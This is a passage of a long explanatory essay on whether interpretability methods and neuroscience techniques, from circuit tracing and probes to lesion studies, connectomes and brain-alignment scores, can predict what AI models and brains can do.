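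The two procedures should also perform differently on longer numbers. Someone who handles each column correctly 99% of the time will get about 90% of ten-digit sums right, because 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. The parallel procedure needs a rough estimate that determines every digit except the last. Estimating to within five is easy enough when the sum is below 200, but for ten-digit numbers the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. The procedure that Lindsey and colleagues describe could hardly work at that length, so a model that adds such numbers reliably must be using a different one. Models that write out their working or run code may not rely on the parallel procedure even for short sums.

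### How much the explanations cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The features don't account for all the activity in the original network, so the diagrams include the remainder as unexplained error. The original method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain these patterns.

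Each diagram covers a single step, such as the choice of "Austin" or "95". A long answer takes thousands of such steps, and the AI research agents that gave up on good ideas too early worked for days. Tracing how they decided that an idea had failed would be a much larger task than tracing a sum. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that explanation methods are still far from accounting for everything language models can do.

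The explanations also depend on people having a good idea of what to look for. Huang and colleagues could search for the upper-limit check because they knew a correct procedure for price questions and had evidence that the model followed it. For most work that employers care about, such as writing a legal argument, nobody can list the intermediate values that a good answer needs. Huang and colleagues reply that partial knowledge can still help, and that programs are beginning to propose mechanisms automatically. Their results on multiple-choice questions support this reply only weakly. Confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on familiar questions, at 0.810 to 0.785, and slightly worse on questions with a misleading option.

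Several explanations can also fit the same evidence. Suppose that suppressing a feature makes a model fail on 36 + 59. The feature might add the last digits, recognise that the question calls for addition, or help the model to print numbers of any kind. All three would explain the failure. Researchers can distinguish between them with more specific tests, such as checking whether the model can still subtract, or whether swapping the feature changes only the last digit. But when a diagram has hundreds of features, researchers have many alternatives to rule out.

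The features themselves depend partly on the method. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can divide the same activity into features in more than one way, and that training the same kind of program again can produce different features. What the features capture together tends to be more stable. Hu and colleagues also cite studies in which the procedure stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the parts that carried it out changed. If this is common, a description of a procedure may help predict what a later model will do, but a list of particular features probably will not.

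An explanation with large gaps can still be useful for prediction, as with the eight-digit calculator. An incomplete explanation is more dangerous when it is used to predict that a system will succeed, because the missing part may be what fails. The convolutional theory of KataGo's blind spot was misleading in this way.

### Whether looking inside beats testing

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence and with ordinary probes, but not with a strong behavioural predictor such as ADeLe, which scored 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Most of the scores for counterfactual simulation are higher, but they are for a different problem. ADeLe makes its prediction before the model sees the question, and its new benchmarks differed from the old ones by more than a small change such as a different currency sign.

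Studies that compare probes with a model's outputs on the same questions give mixed results. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes predicted errors better on questions designed around popular misconceptions, which a model may confidently repeat. On ordinary questions, the two were about equally good. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports that activations at the first word of an answer predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the answer would be right, while asking the model directly was of little use. But asking a model whether it is right is a weak form of behavioural evidence. In the small experiment on Gemma, better behavioural evidence predicted clearly better than a simple formula based on activations.

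Looking inside a model has therefore improved predictions mainly when the task stayed the same, researchers knew the mechanism, and changes in wording or format made the model's confidence misleading. None of these studies shows that looking inside predicts success on new kinds of work better than varied testing does. A fair comparison would test a behavioural predictor, an internal predictor and a combination of the two on the same model and the same new tasks. The combination might well predict best, since test results show how often a model fails and its activations may show which answers to doubt.

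*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also treats evidence from mechanisms and behaviour as complementary. An internal account can suggest tests that nobody would otherwise have thought of. For example, the parallel paths suggest checking whether answers to sums without a carry are ever off by ten. If such errors appear, the tester has learned something about thousands of other sums, and if they don't, she knows that the account is wrong or incomplete.

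As with ADeLe, using a forecast for a model to compare it with people requires human results, and Huang and colleagues did not test people. AUC-ROC also does not show the model's own success rate, because a forecast can score a perfect 1 whether the model is right 20% or 90% of the time.

We lack human results for addition too. Knowing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds is not enough to determine whether it makes fewer mistakes than an adult without a pencil, who may not use the method taught in school. To add 36 and 59, she may add 36 and 60 and then subtract 1, in which case her mistakes are more likely to be off by one or two than by ten.

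## What neuroscience adds to the comparison

An adult who adds 36 and 59 in her head may not be able to say how she did it, and her mistakes are only indirect evidence of her method. Neuroscientists can look for the method in her brain. They have versions of most of the experiments that interpretability researchers perform on artificial neural networks, and they invented several of those experiments, but they cannot copy, reset or fully read a brain.

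### What each method can show

A lesion is damage to part of a brain, the counterpart of an ablation in a network. Researchers do not damage human brains on purpose, so they study people who have had strokes, injuries or operations. If a patient has lost one ability and kept another, the two abilities have dissociated. This is weak evidence that they depend on separate machinery, because the lost ability may just have been the harder one. *Methods matter* describes stronger evidence, the double dissociation, in which a lesion somewhere else impairs the second ability and spares the first. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example. Damage to Broca's area, towards the front of the brain, impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs understanding speech. If understanding were just easier than speaking, damage should never impair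 it more than speaking.

Lesions are hard to interpret because the rest of the brain responds to them. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. Researchers might therefore have disagreed about whether the region was necessary for singing, depending on whether they had only silenced it or had tested the damaged birds after a few weeks.

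Stimulation adds activity instead of removing it. Surgeons sometimes apply a weak current to the brain of an awake patient to find out where it interrupts speech before they cut. In animals, researchers can genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. Hu and colleagues report experiments of this kind on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a moment before making it. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover in time. Each half can therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other, which a single lesion could not have shown.

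Recording brain activity, like probing an artificial network, shows what information is present but not whether it is used. Researchers can read the category of an object someone is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but Hu and colleagues note that only some of these signals predict how people sort the objects. Even a neuron that fires for one kind of object may have no part in recognising it. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, Grace Lindsay's team traced the flow of information through an entire artificial network and found that its most selective units contributed nothing to its ability to identify things.

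Functional MRI shows which brain regions become more active during a task, but it is too coarse to show how the brain does the task. If a region is more active during sums than during reading, it is probably involved in sums, but the activity could come from recalling number facts, carrying digits or concentrating. A wiring map, or connectome, records which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers cut preserved tissue into thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice, so they cannot map a living person's brain this way.

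Researchers have full access to an artificial network, unlike a brain, and *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) concludes that almost any experiment on a network is possible. One might expect neuroscience to fall short only because it lacks such access.

### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this by applying neuroscience's methods, with complete access, to a microprocessor that engineers already understood. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had described something similar as a thought experiment. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with no picture all have a damaged video card, but is no closer to knowing how a computer works.

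Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, tiny electrical switches, connect. This map let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip perfectly and record every transistor at every moment. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulated chip started each game and ran it for ten seconds with nobody playing.

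Students of electrical engineering learn what a good explanation of such a chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, executes it and fetches the next. Some instructions add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores on the chip. A circuit called an adder does the addition, and it is built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the usual analyses would lead anyone to this description.

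They first analysed the chip's wiring, using a program from their earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). The program sorts cells into types by their connections and positions. On part of the chip, it found groups that a computer architect would recognise, such as the transistors that hold a value between clock ticks. However, the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show what the circuits compute.

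In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it "on", and checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that only one game needed belong to general circuits such as adders, which that game happened to use while starting and the others did not. From the lesion results, a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games.

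The recordings looked surprisingly like recordings from brains:

| Analysis | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single transistors | Some switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Groups of 64 transistors | Pairs were almost unrelated, but the group as a whole was far from independent | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
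| Average activity of each region | Each region had its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it does not affect them | The first half is right and the second is wrong |
| Six patterns summarising all the activity | Some followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but do not explain how the chip processes information |

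Some of these results are true, and a few are useful. The lesion study even supports a prediction about damage, since a fourth game would probably also need most of the 1,560 transistors that all three games needed. But someone who knows the design can predict what the undamaged chip will do with programs nobody has tried. For example, it can run a chess program if the program fits in memory. Its registers hold eight binary digits and so count only to 255, so adding 100 to 200 in a single step will leave 44 in the register, while a separate signal records the carry. None of the analyses would have led to either prediction.

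### How neuroscientists replied

In The Atlantic's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*, Rafael Yuste, who develops tools for recording from neurons, disputes the criticism. He argues that neuroscientists still do not understand the brain because they have had to study a few cells at a time, which is like watching television one pixel at a time, and that they need to see whole circuits at work. This is a good reason to build better instruments, but it does not answer the experiment by Jonas and Kording, who had complete data on the system they studied.

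*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* blames the way the methods were used. Ten seconds of a game without a player is hardly behaviour, it argues, and the analyses tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how objects move in the game, how players score and what the joystick does, and then look for the parts of the chip that produce these features.

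Krakauer and colleagues' best example is how a barn owl finds a mouse in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain delays the signals from each ear by different amounts, and that certain neurons fire only when signals from both ears arrive at the same moment. Which neuron fires therefore indicates the sound's direction. Researchers later looked for such a circuit in barn owls and largely found it. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that any amount of recording would have led researchers to the circuit without the theory. But gerbils solve the same problem by a different procedure, so a good explanation of one animal may not apply to another.

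Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, argues that lesion studies may suit brains better than chips. A damaged chip either starts the game or crashes, whereas damage to a brain often changes behaviour slightly, which is more informative. He describes experiments on young zebrafish in which researchers recorded nearly every neuron, destroyed small groups that were active during swimming, and stimulated such groups to see which others responded. Jonas and Kording did not try stimulation. Benster thinks an engineer could use it to work out a chip from the bottom up, starting with a single transistor and moving on to gates and adders. He notes that this is difficult with a brain because nobody knows what its equivalents of gates and adders are, or whether it has any.

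Another objection is that lesioning one part at a time can miss parts that matter. If a circuit has a spare, removing either copy has no effect, so single lesions would make both look unimportant. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* discusses the microprocessor study as an example of this approach and argues that even lesioning every part in turn can mislead when parts depend on one another. Disabling several parts at once would help, but even this chip has over six million pairs of transistors to test.

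Jonas and Kording would accept much of this. They write that they could have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating one operation, and that knowing about adders would have told them what to look for. They acknowledge that a chip is a poor model of a brain in many ways. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes trying the methods on trained networks instead. These networks are more like brains in some respects, but they normally lack the random variation that some analyses of neurons rely on.

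The replies show that the methods can test an idea about a procedure, but not that they can discover one from data alone. The interpretability work on the price questions was a similar kind of test, since the researchers knew in advance which checks to look for.

### Predicting intelligence from brain scans

A scan might still predict how well someone will do without revealing how she does it. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015) used functional MRI to measure how closely activity rose and fell together in each pair of 268 brain regions, which gave 35,778 numbers per person. They used these numbers to predict the scores of 118 people on a test of reasoning with visual patterns, each time fitting a simple formula to everyone except the person whose score they were predicting. The predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the real scores. By the formula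 used earlier for brain size, that puts two random people in the right order two times in three.

A sample of 118 was large for the time. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) found that a typical study of this kind had about 25 participants. In 95% of samples that small, the correlation between two unrelated quantities will fall between −0.4 and 0.4. If researchers publish mainly the strong results, many of those will be due to chance. Marek and colleagues used scans of about 50,000 people and found that the typical correlation between a single feature of the brain and a measure such as intelligence was about 0.01. The largest that was replicated in a second sample was 0.16.

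Their title applies better to single features than to formulas that combine thousands of them, as Finn's did. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied that results from such formulas can replicate with moderately sized samples. Dubois and colleagues (2018) had used scans of 884 people to predict a general score based on several mental tests, and accounted for about 20% of the variation, or a correlation of about 0.45. Their participants came from the same research project as Finn's, and formulas usually predict less accurately for people scanned elsewhere.

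*Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) showed that longer scans can partly make up for scanning fewer people. On average, 30-minute scans matched the accuracy of the common 10-minute scans at 22% lower cost. Predictions from scans have therefore become more trustworthy since 2015, but even good ones leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

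None of these studies shows what human brains in general can do. A correlation measures whether people who are above average on one quantity are also above average on another, so it would stay the same if everyone's score rose by ten points. Comparing people with an AI system requires knowing the level of human performance, which comes from giving people the test, not from a formula that ranks them by their scans. Abilities that nearly every participant has, such as following a story or finding the way home, also barely affect the correlation because they contribute almost nothing to differences in scores. Yet these abilities may be what separates people from a machine.

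### What wiring maps can predict

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. In 2017, Krakauer and colleagues still called the understanding of how this structure produces the worm's behaviour "frustratingly incomplete".

Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found part of the reason. They used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from those expected from the map of connections. Some signals travelled by chemicals that spread through the worm's body without crossing a synapse, so their routes do not appear on the map. The map also does not show how strong a connection is, and it does not always show whether the connection excites or inhibits the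 next cell.

The fruit fly's brain is far larger, but predictions from it have been more successful. In 2024 a large collaboration published a map of an adult fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) turned most of the map into a simulation with very few assumptions. Every neuron follows the same rule. It adds up incoming pulses, slowly loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total passes a threshold. A connection's strength is its number of synapses, and whether its effect is positive or negative depends on the chemical that the sending neuron probably uses.

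When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts. They used the simulation to predict which neurons respond to tastes and which ones start feeding, and about nine in ten predictions matched experiments on real flies. The predictions came from simulating a mechanism, and many were about neurons that no one had yet tested. However, they concern short, direct paths from a sense to a muscle, and the simulated fly does not learn or have hormones that make it hungry.

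Wiring was more informative when researchers combined it with knowledge of a task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the layout of the fly's motion-sensing circuits. They did not know how strong the connections were, so they set the strengths by training the network to detect motion. The network's units then responded to images in ways that agreed with measurements of real neurons from 26 earlier studies. This supports Krakauer's view that one should start with what the system has to do.

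A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. When the map of the fly's brain appeared, the largest detailed map of human brain tissue covered about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain. Even a complete and accurate simulation of a person would not explain how she thinks, just as the perfect simulation of the 6502 did not explain the chip. It would mainly help a comparison by allowing more behavioural tests, because researchers could test identical copies of her, as they can with a language model.

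### Language, reasoning and a forecast about AI

Neuroscience has contributed most to forecasting AI through an older and simpler kind of finding, that one ability can exist without another. *From Action to Cognition* argues that such findings were always the main achievement of lesion studies. These studies show which functions are separate components, even if each function is spread over many parts of the brain.

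Language and reasoning, for example, seem to depend on largely different brain regions. People with severe aphasia have lost much of their ability to use language, usually after a stroke. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley and colleagues, 2005) describes three such patients who could not reliably tell who did what in sentences like "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man". They still understood the difference between 12 − 5 and 5 − 12, and could do sums with brackets. Woolgar and colleagues (2018) found that damage to a set of frontal and parietal regions, active during many kinds of difficult thinking, predicted lower scores on reasoning tests, while damage to the language regions did not. In scans of healthy people, the language regions respond strongly to sentences and hardly at all to arithmetic, and reading computer code mainly engages the regions for difficult thinking.

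Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, applied this to AI. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. In humans, these depend on brain areas outside the language regions. Training a network to predict the next word mostly rewards formal competence, since every sentence has grammar but few require a chain of reasoning. They therefore expected such training to produce fluent language well before reliable reasoning. They expected reasoning to also need either separate modules or training that encouraged specialised parts to form inside the network.

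The first half of this was partly a description, because when the paper first circulated in January 2023, anyone could see that ChatGPT wrote grammatical English and made mistakes in logic. The second half was a forecast, and it has done fairly well. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models provides an unusually clean test. A model that had learned mostly by predicting text, and was already fluent, averaged 15.6% on AIME 2024, a set of difficult American competition problems. DeepSeek then trained it in a different way, by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check, and its score rose to 71%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all of the FrontierMath problems that are hardest for specialists.

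The analogy with the brain was less helpful about what that training would require. DeepSeek changed the weights of the same network rather than adding a reasoning module, and the model reasoned by writing out text, whereas the patients with aphasia could do sums with very little language. Specialised parts may have formed inside the network, a possibility Mahowald and colleagues allowed for. Because they allowed for either outcome, the result only weakly supports their view of how the parts should be organised. The analogy also gave no indication of timing. Kanwisher, one of the paper's contributors, told The Transmitter that language and thought are separate in the brain and that this insight can be applied to language models. The article described the models of the time as mostly models of the brain's language areas. Within about two years, that description had become a poor guide to which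 problems language models could solve.

Someone could have made the same forecast without neuroscience, by noticing that ordinary text contains much more grammar than logic or by testing successive models on both. The evidence from patients added a reason to take the pattern seriously. Fluent people usually reason soundly, so listeners treat fluency as a sign of sound reasoning. Aphasia shows that the two can occur separately even in humans, so fluency in an unfamiliar system is weak evidence that it can reason.

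The split between language and reasoning does not show which kinds of reasoning an AI system will find hard. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering and bad at deciding when to give up on an idea, and both count as functional competence. Another finding from brain damage may fit the agents better. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe damage who did well on intelligence tests but could not organise a simple shopping trip. They broke rules, left errands unfinished and used their time badly. An argument like the one Mahowald and colleagues made might have led one to expect AI systems to master examination problems before open-ended work. That prediction would have been right about the research agents, but it is easy to choose matching patients once the results are known.

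## Comparing the insides of networks and brains

The comparison between the research agents and the patients with frontal lobe damage was an analogy between two patterns of behaviour, but researchers can also compare a network with a brain directly. They give both the same pictures or sentences, record the activity in each, and calculate how closely the two records match, which they call brain alignment. High alignment might mean that a network will do well wherever people do well, or only that it processes its input in a similar way. In the second case, alignment could help predict which mistakes the network will make, but not whether it will make more of them than a person.

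### Which items each system treats as alike

No particular neuron in a brain corresponds to a particular unit in a network, so researchers cannot match the two records number by number. Representational similarity analysis gets around this by comparing pairs of items within each system. Suppose that a network has four units, which respond to three pictures as follows:

| Picture | Activations |
|---|---|
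| Dog | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| Cat | 3, 4, 0, 1 |
| Car | 1, 3, 4, 0 |

For each pair of pictures, a researcher calculates the correlation r between the two lists of activations and takes 1 − r as the pair's dissimilarity. The lists for the dog and the cat correlate at 0.8, so their dissimilarity is 0.2. The researcher then does the same with the brain recordings, which may come from hundreds of sites instead of four. The brain figures are also invented. The ranks run from the most similar pair to the least similar.

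| Pair | Network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 (rank 1) | 0.3 (rank 1) |
| Dog and car | 0.9 (rank 2) | 0.8 (rank 3) |
| Cat and car | 1.1 (rank 3) | 0.6 (rank 2) |

In both systems, the responses to the dog and the cat are the most alike, but the systems differ on which pair is least alike. The correlation between the two columns of ranks is 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. Three pairs can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated systems would match perfectly by chance one time in six. Real studies use more items, and eight items give 28 pairs.

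The calculation does not depend on why two items produce similar activity. A brain might respond similarly to the dog and the cat because of their shapes, and a network because both photographs show a carpet. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would need a picture with a different background, such as a dog on a road. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) adds that the result can change with the choice of network layer and distance measure, and that the chosen measure may not correspond to anything psychological.

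### Predicting a recording from a network

The other main method, linear prediction, tries to reproduce the recordings themselves. For each recording site, researchers look for weights w and a constant b that turn the network's activations a into the site's response:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights using most of the pictures and test the formula on the rest. A network layer may have thousands of activations, enough to fit almost any set of responses by chance, so researchers usually also penalise large weights.

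Even a perfect formula would make some errors, because a neuron does not respond identically each time an animal sees the same picture. Researchers estimate this noise by showing every picture many times, averaging the responses in each half of the presentations, and correlating the halves. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, then divide the raw correlation between prediction and response by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. If the raw correlation is 0.6, the neuron's reliability is 0.81 and the prediction has no noise, the corrected correlation is

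0.6 / √(0.81 × 1) ≈ 0.67

Squaring this shows that the network accounts for about 44% of the predictable variation, compared with 36% without the correction. The amount of noise can differ between animals. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 162 networks with two monkeys, and the median limit on the correlation was 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other.

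A good score means the network's activity contains the information needed to predict the neurons' responses, at least for the kind of picture tested. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* notes that researchers often fit and test the formulas that make these predictions on a single kind of picture, such as photographs of natural objects.

### Ranking networks by their likeness to the brain

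Schrimpf and colleagues introduced a ranking of this kind, Brain-Score, in 2018. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the overall score as the average of four parts. Two measure how well a network predicts the activity of neurons in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which are later stages of a monkey's visual system. The third compares the network's choices with people's when identifying the object in a picture. The fourth concerns how quickly the object's category can be read from activity in IT. The third part rewards a network for making the same mistakes as people, which would lower its score on an ordinary accuracy test.

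The 2019 paper also presented CORnet-S, which led the ranking at the time. Geirhos and colleagues found that CORnet-S matched people's mistakes no better than ResNet-50 did, despite its lead in predicting neurons' responses.

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reported that later, more accurate networks were worse at predicting these responses.

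Brain alignment and object recognition performance should eventually diverge. Alignment is highest when a network's activity matches the brain's, and such a network would presumably recognise objects about as well as the brain's owner, not better. A network that outperforms people must differ from them somewhere. A low alignment score also can't distinguish a network that is much worse than people from one that is much better.

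The match between networks and brains may also be weaker when an animal is performing a task. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex less well when monkeys were doing a recognition task than when they were just looking at pictures. Yet the activity recorded during the task better predicted which pictures the monkeys would get right.

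### Good predictions from unlike mechanisms

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, argues that good predictions don't show that a network works the way the brain does. Many properties of objects occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on one property can predict the activity of neurons that respond to another. Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers* summarises his view that good predictions can hide important differences, and that researchers should instead run experiments that test particular hypotheses, as psychologists do. For example, an experimenter could combine the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant and see which determines the answer.

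Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, gives an example from her own research. Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in parts of the auditory cortex that process the sounds of speech. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, and when her team removed the information about word length from a model's activations, the model could no longer predict this activity. Toneva says her team caught the problem only because neuroscientists already understand this region fairly well.

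*Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) describes a similar problem in vision research. The study used language models to predict how the visual cortex of four people and six macaques responded to 1,000 captioned photographs. The models predicted the monkeys' responses in much the same way as the people's. Some researchers had taken the models' success with people as a sign that language shapes human vision, but macaques have no language, so that success is not evidence for the claim.

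The problem also affects models built to imitate people. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Its makers reported that this training brought its internal activity closer to human brain activity. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that models without such training could also align closely with brain scans. They argue that a model and a person may show similar activity simply because they receive the same descriptions and must give the same kinds of response.

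None of these cases shows that networks and brains always work differently. Toneva's experiment also suggests how to answer Bowers. If researchers can name the property that a network shares with a brain, they can remove that property from the network and see whether the match disappears.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Linear prediction can also make a network look more brain-like than it is, because the formula can ignore most of the network. For example, if neurons respond only to an object's shape, and a network has some units that respond to shape and others to surface texture, a formula can predict the neurons perfectly by giving the texture units a weight of zero. But if shape and texture vary independently, no formula can predict the texture units from the neurons.

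In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used this reversal as a test. Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version in March 2026. They recorded neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as elephants, chairs and planes, against varied backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same objects in altered forms, such as outlines and drawings.

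Networks that did well by the usual measure, which is how accurately neurons' responses can be predicted from a network's units, explained about half of the variation in those responses. But these networks often had units whose responses could not be predicted from the neurons. When Muzellec and Kar compared the neurons of two monkeys in the same way, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

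The researchers may have recorded too few neurons to predict much. An earlier account of the work, *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, mentions 288 recording sites, while a single layer of a network can have many thousands of units. The result for pairs of monkeys partly addresses this concern, because it shows that the method does not always produce a gap. But both sides of that comparison were samples of neurons from the same region, so some of the networks' unusual features might still have counterparts in unrecorded cells there or elsewhere in the brain.

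The differences between individual brains also provide a sensible standard for judging a network. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should pass only if its internal activity differs from a brain's no more than individual brains differ from one another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) suggests finding the strictest type of formula that can still accurately translate one animal's brain activity into another's, then using only that type to translate between animals and models in both directions.

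Kostousov and colleagues deliberately reduced the gap in a network trained on unlabelled pictures to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture. They added a training penalty that concentrated the variation in the network's activity in fewer dimensions, leaving less that the neurons' activity could fail to explain. On recordings from 168 sites, the share of the network's variation that the neurons' activity could explain rose from 12% to 29%.

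This had a cost in the usual direction, which Kostousov and colleagues call modest. They combine the two directions into one score with the formula

combined score = 2FR / (F + R)

where F is how well the network predicts the neurons and R is how well the neurons predict the network. The combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. Together with the values of R, this implies that F fell from roughly 60% to about a third, which is a large loss. Much of the gain in symmetry therefore came from a network that predicted the brain less well. None of these figures shows whether the altered network recognises objects better or worse.

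The reverse test does help predict similar behaviour. In the study described earlier, 80 people and the two monkeys had to tell objects apart. The 10% of a network's units that best matched the neurons predicted the accuracy of both people and monkeys better than the 10% that matched worst. The brain-like units are therefore more useful for predicting which pictures people will find hard.

The other units also matter for judging whether the network will outperform people. Kar thinks that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use. If he is right, a network could become better at recognising objects by adding features that the brain lacks, which would lower its reverse score.

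### Whether a language model relies on its brain-like parts

Even if part of a network resembles a brain, the network may not depend on that part for its answers. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 17 open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion weights.

The human data came from an earlier experiment with 25 adults, five of whom left before the last session. The participants saw rows of seven icons and had to choose the missing eighth from four options. Each row followed one of eight patterns. In AAABAAA, for example, the next icon is B. The experimenters recorded the participants' eye movements and the electrical activity at their scalps (EEG). For each pattern, the researchers averaged the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head over the 600 milliseconds after a participant's eyes landed on an icon. They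 then calculated how much the signals differed for each of the 28 pairs of patterns.

The language models received the same patterns as words or symbols, after three solved examples, and had to answer immediately. Llama-3.1-70B got 70.5% right. Pinier and colleagues gave every attention head in each model three scores:

- The brain score is the rank correlation between the head's 28 dissimilarities and the human ones, as in the example with the dog, the cat and the car.
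- The causal score comes from activation patching. The researchers copied the head's output from prompts with intact patterns into prompts with scrambled ones, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.
- The concept score measures whether the head's output depends on the pattern itself, whether the items are English words, German words or symbols, and whatever the form of the question.

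Brain scores and causal scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017 across the models. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score, highest first, and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of heads at random.

| Order of removal | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
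|---|---|---|
| Causal score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing just 125 of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 attention heads, those with the highest causal scores, lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing.

The 42.6 points are a demanding standard for the brain-aligned heads, because the researchers chose the other heads for their effect on this task. Removing heads at random is the fairer comparison. By that standard, the brain-aligned heads mattered, since removing them did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models.

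The brain scores may also be noisy. If 28 pairs of unrelated values were independent, their rank correlation would exceed 0.38 by chance about 2.5% of the time, which would mean about 128 heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The 28 pairs are not independent because they come from only eight patterns, which makes chance matches harder to rule out. If the ranking is partly due to chance, removing heads by rank will have an effect closer to that of removing them at random, even if truly brain-like heads are important. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single summary of the EEG, which may reflect how people looked at the icons and how hard they found the task as well as how they reasoned. They add that other heads may have compensated for some of those they removed.

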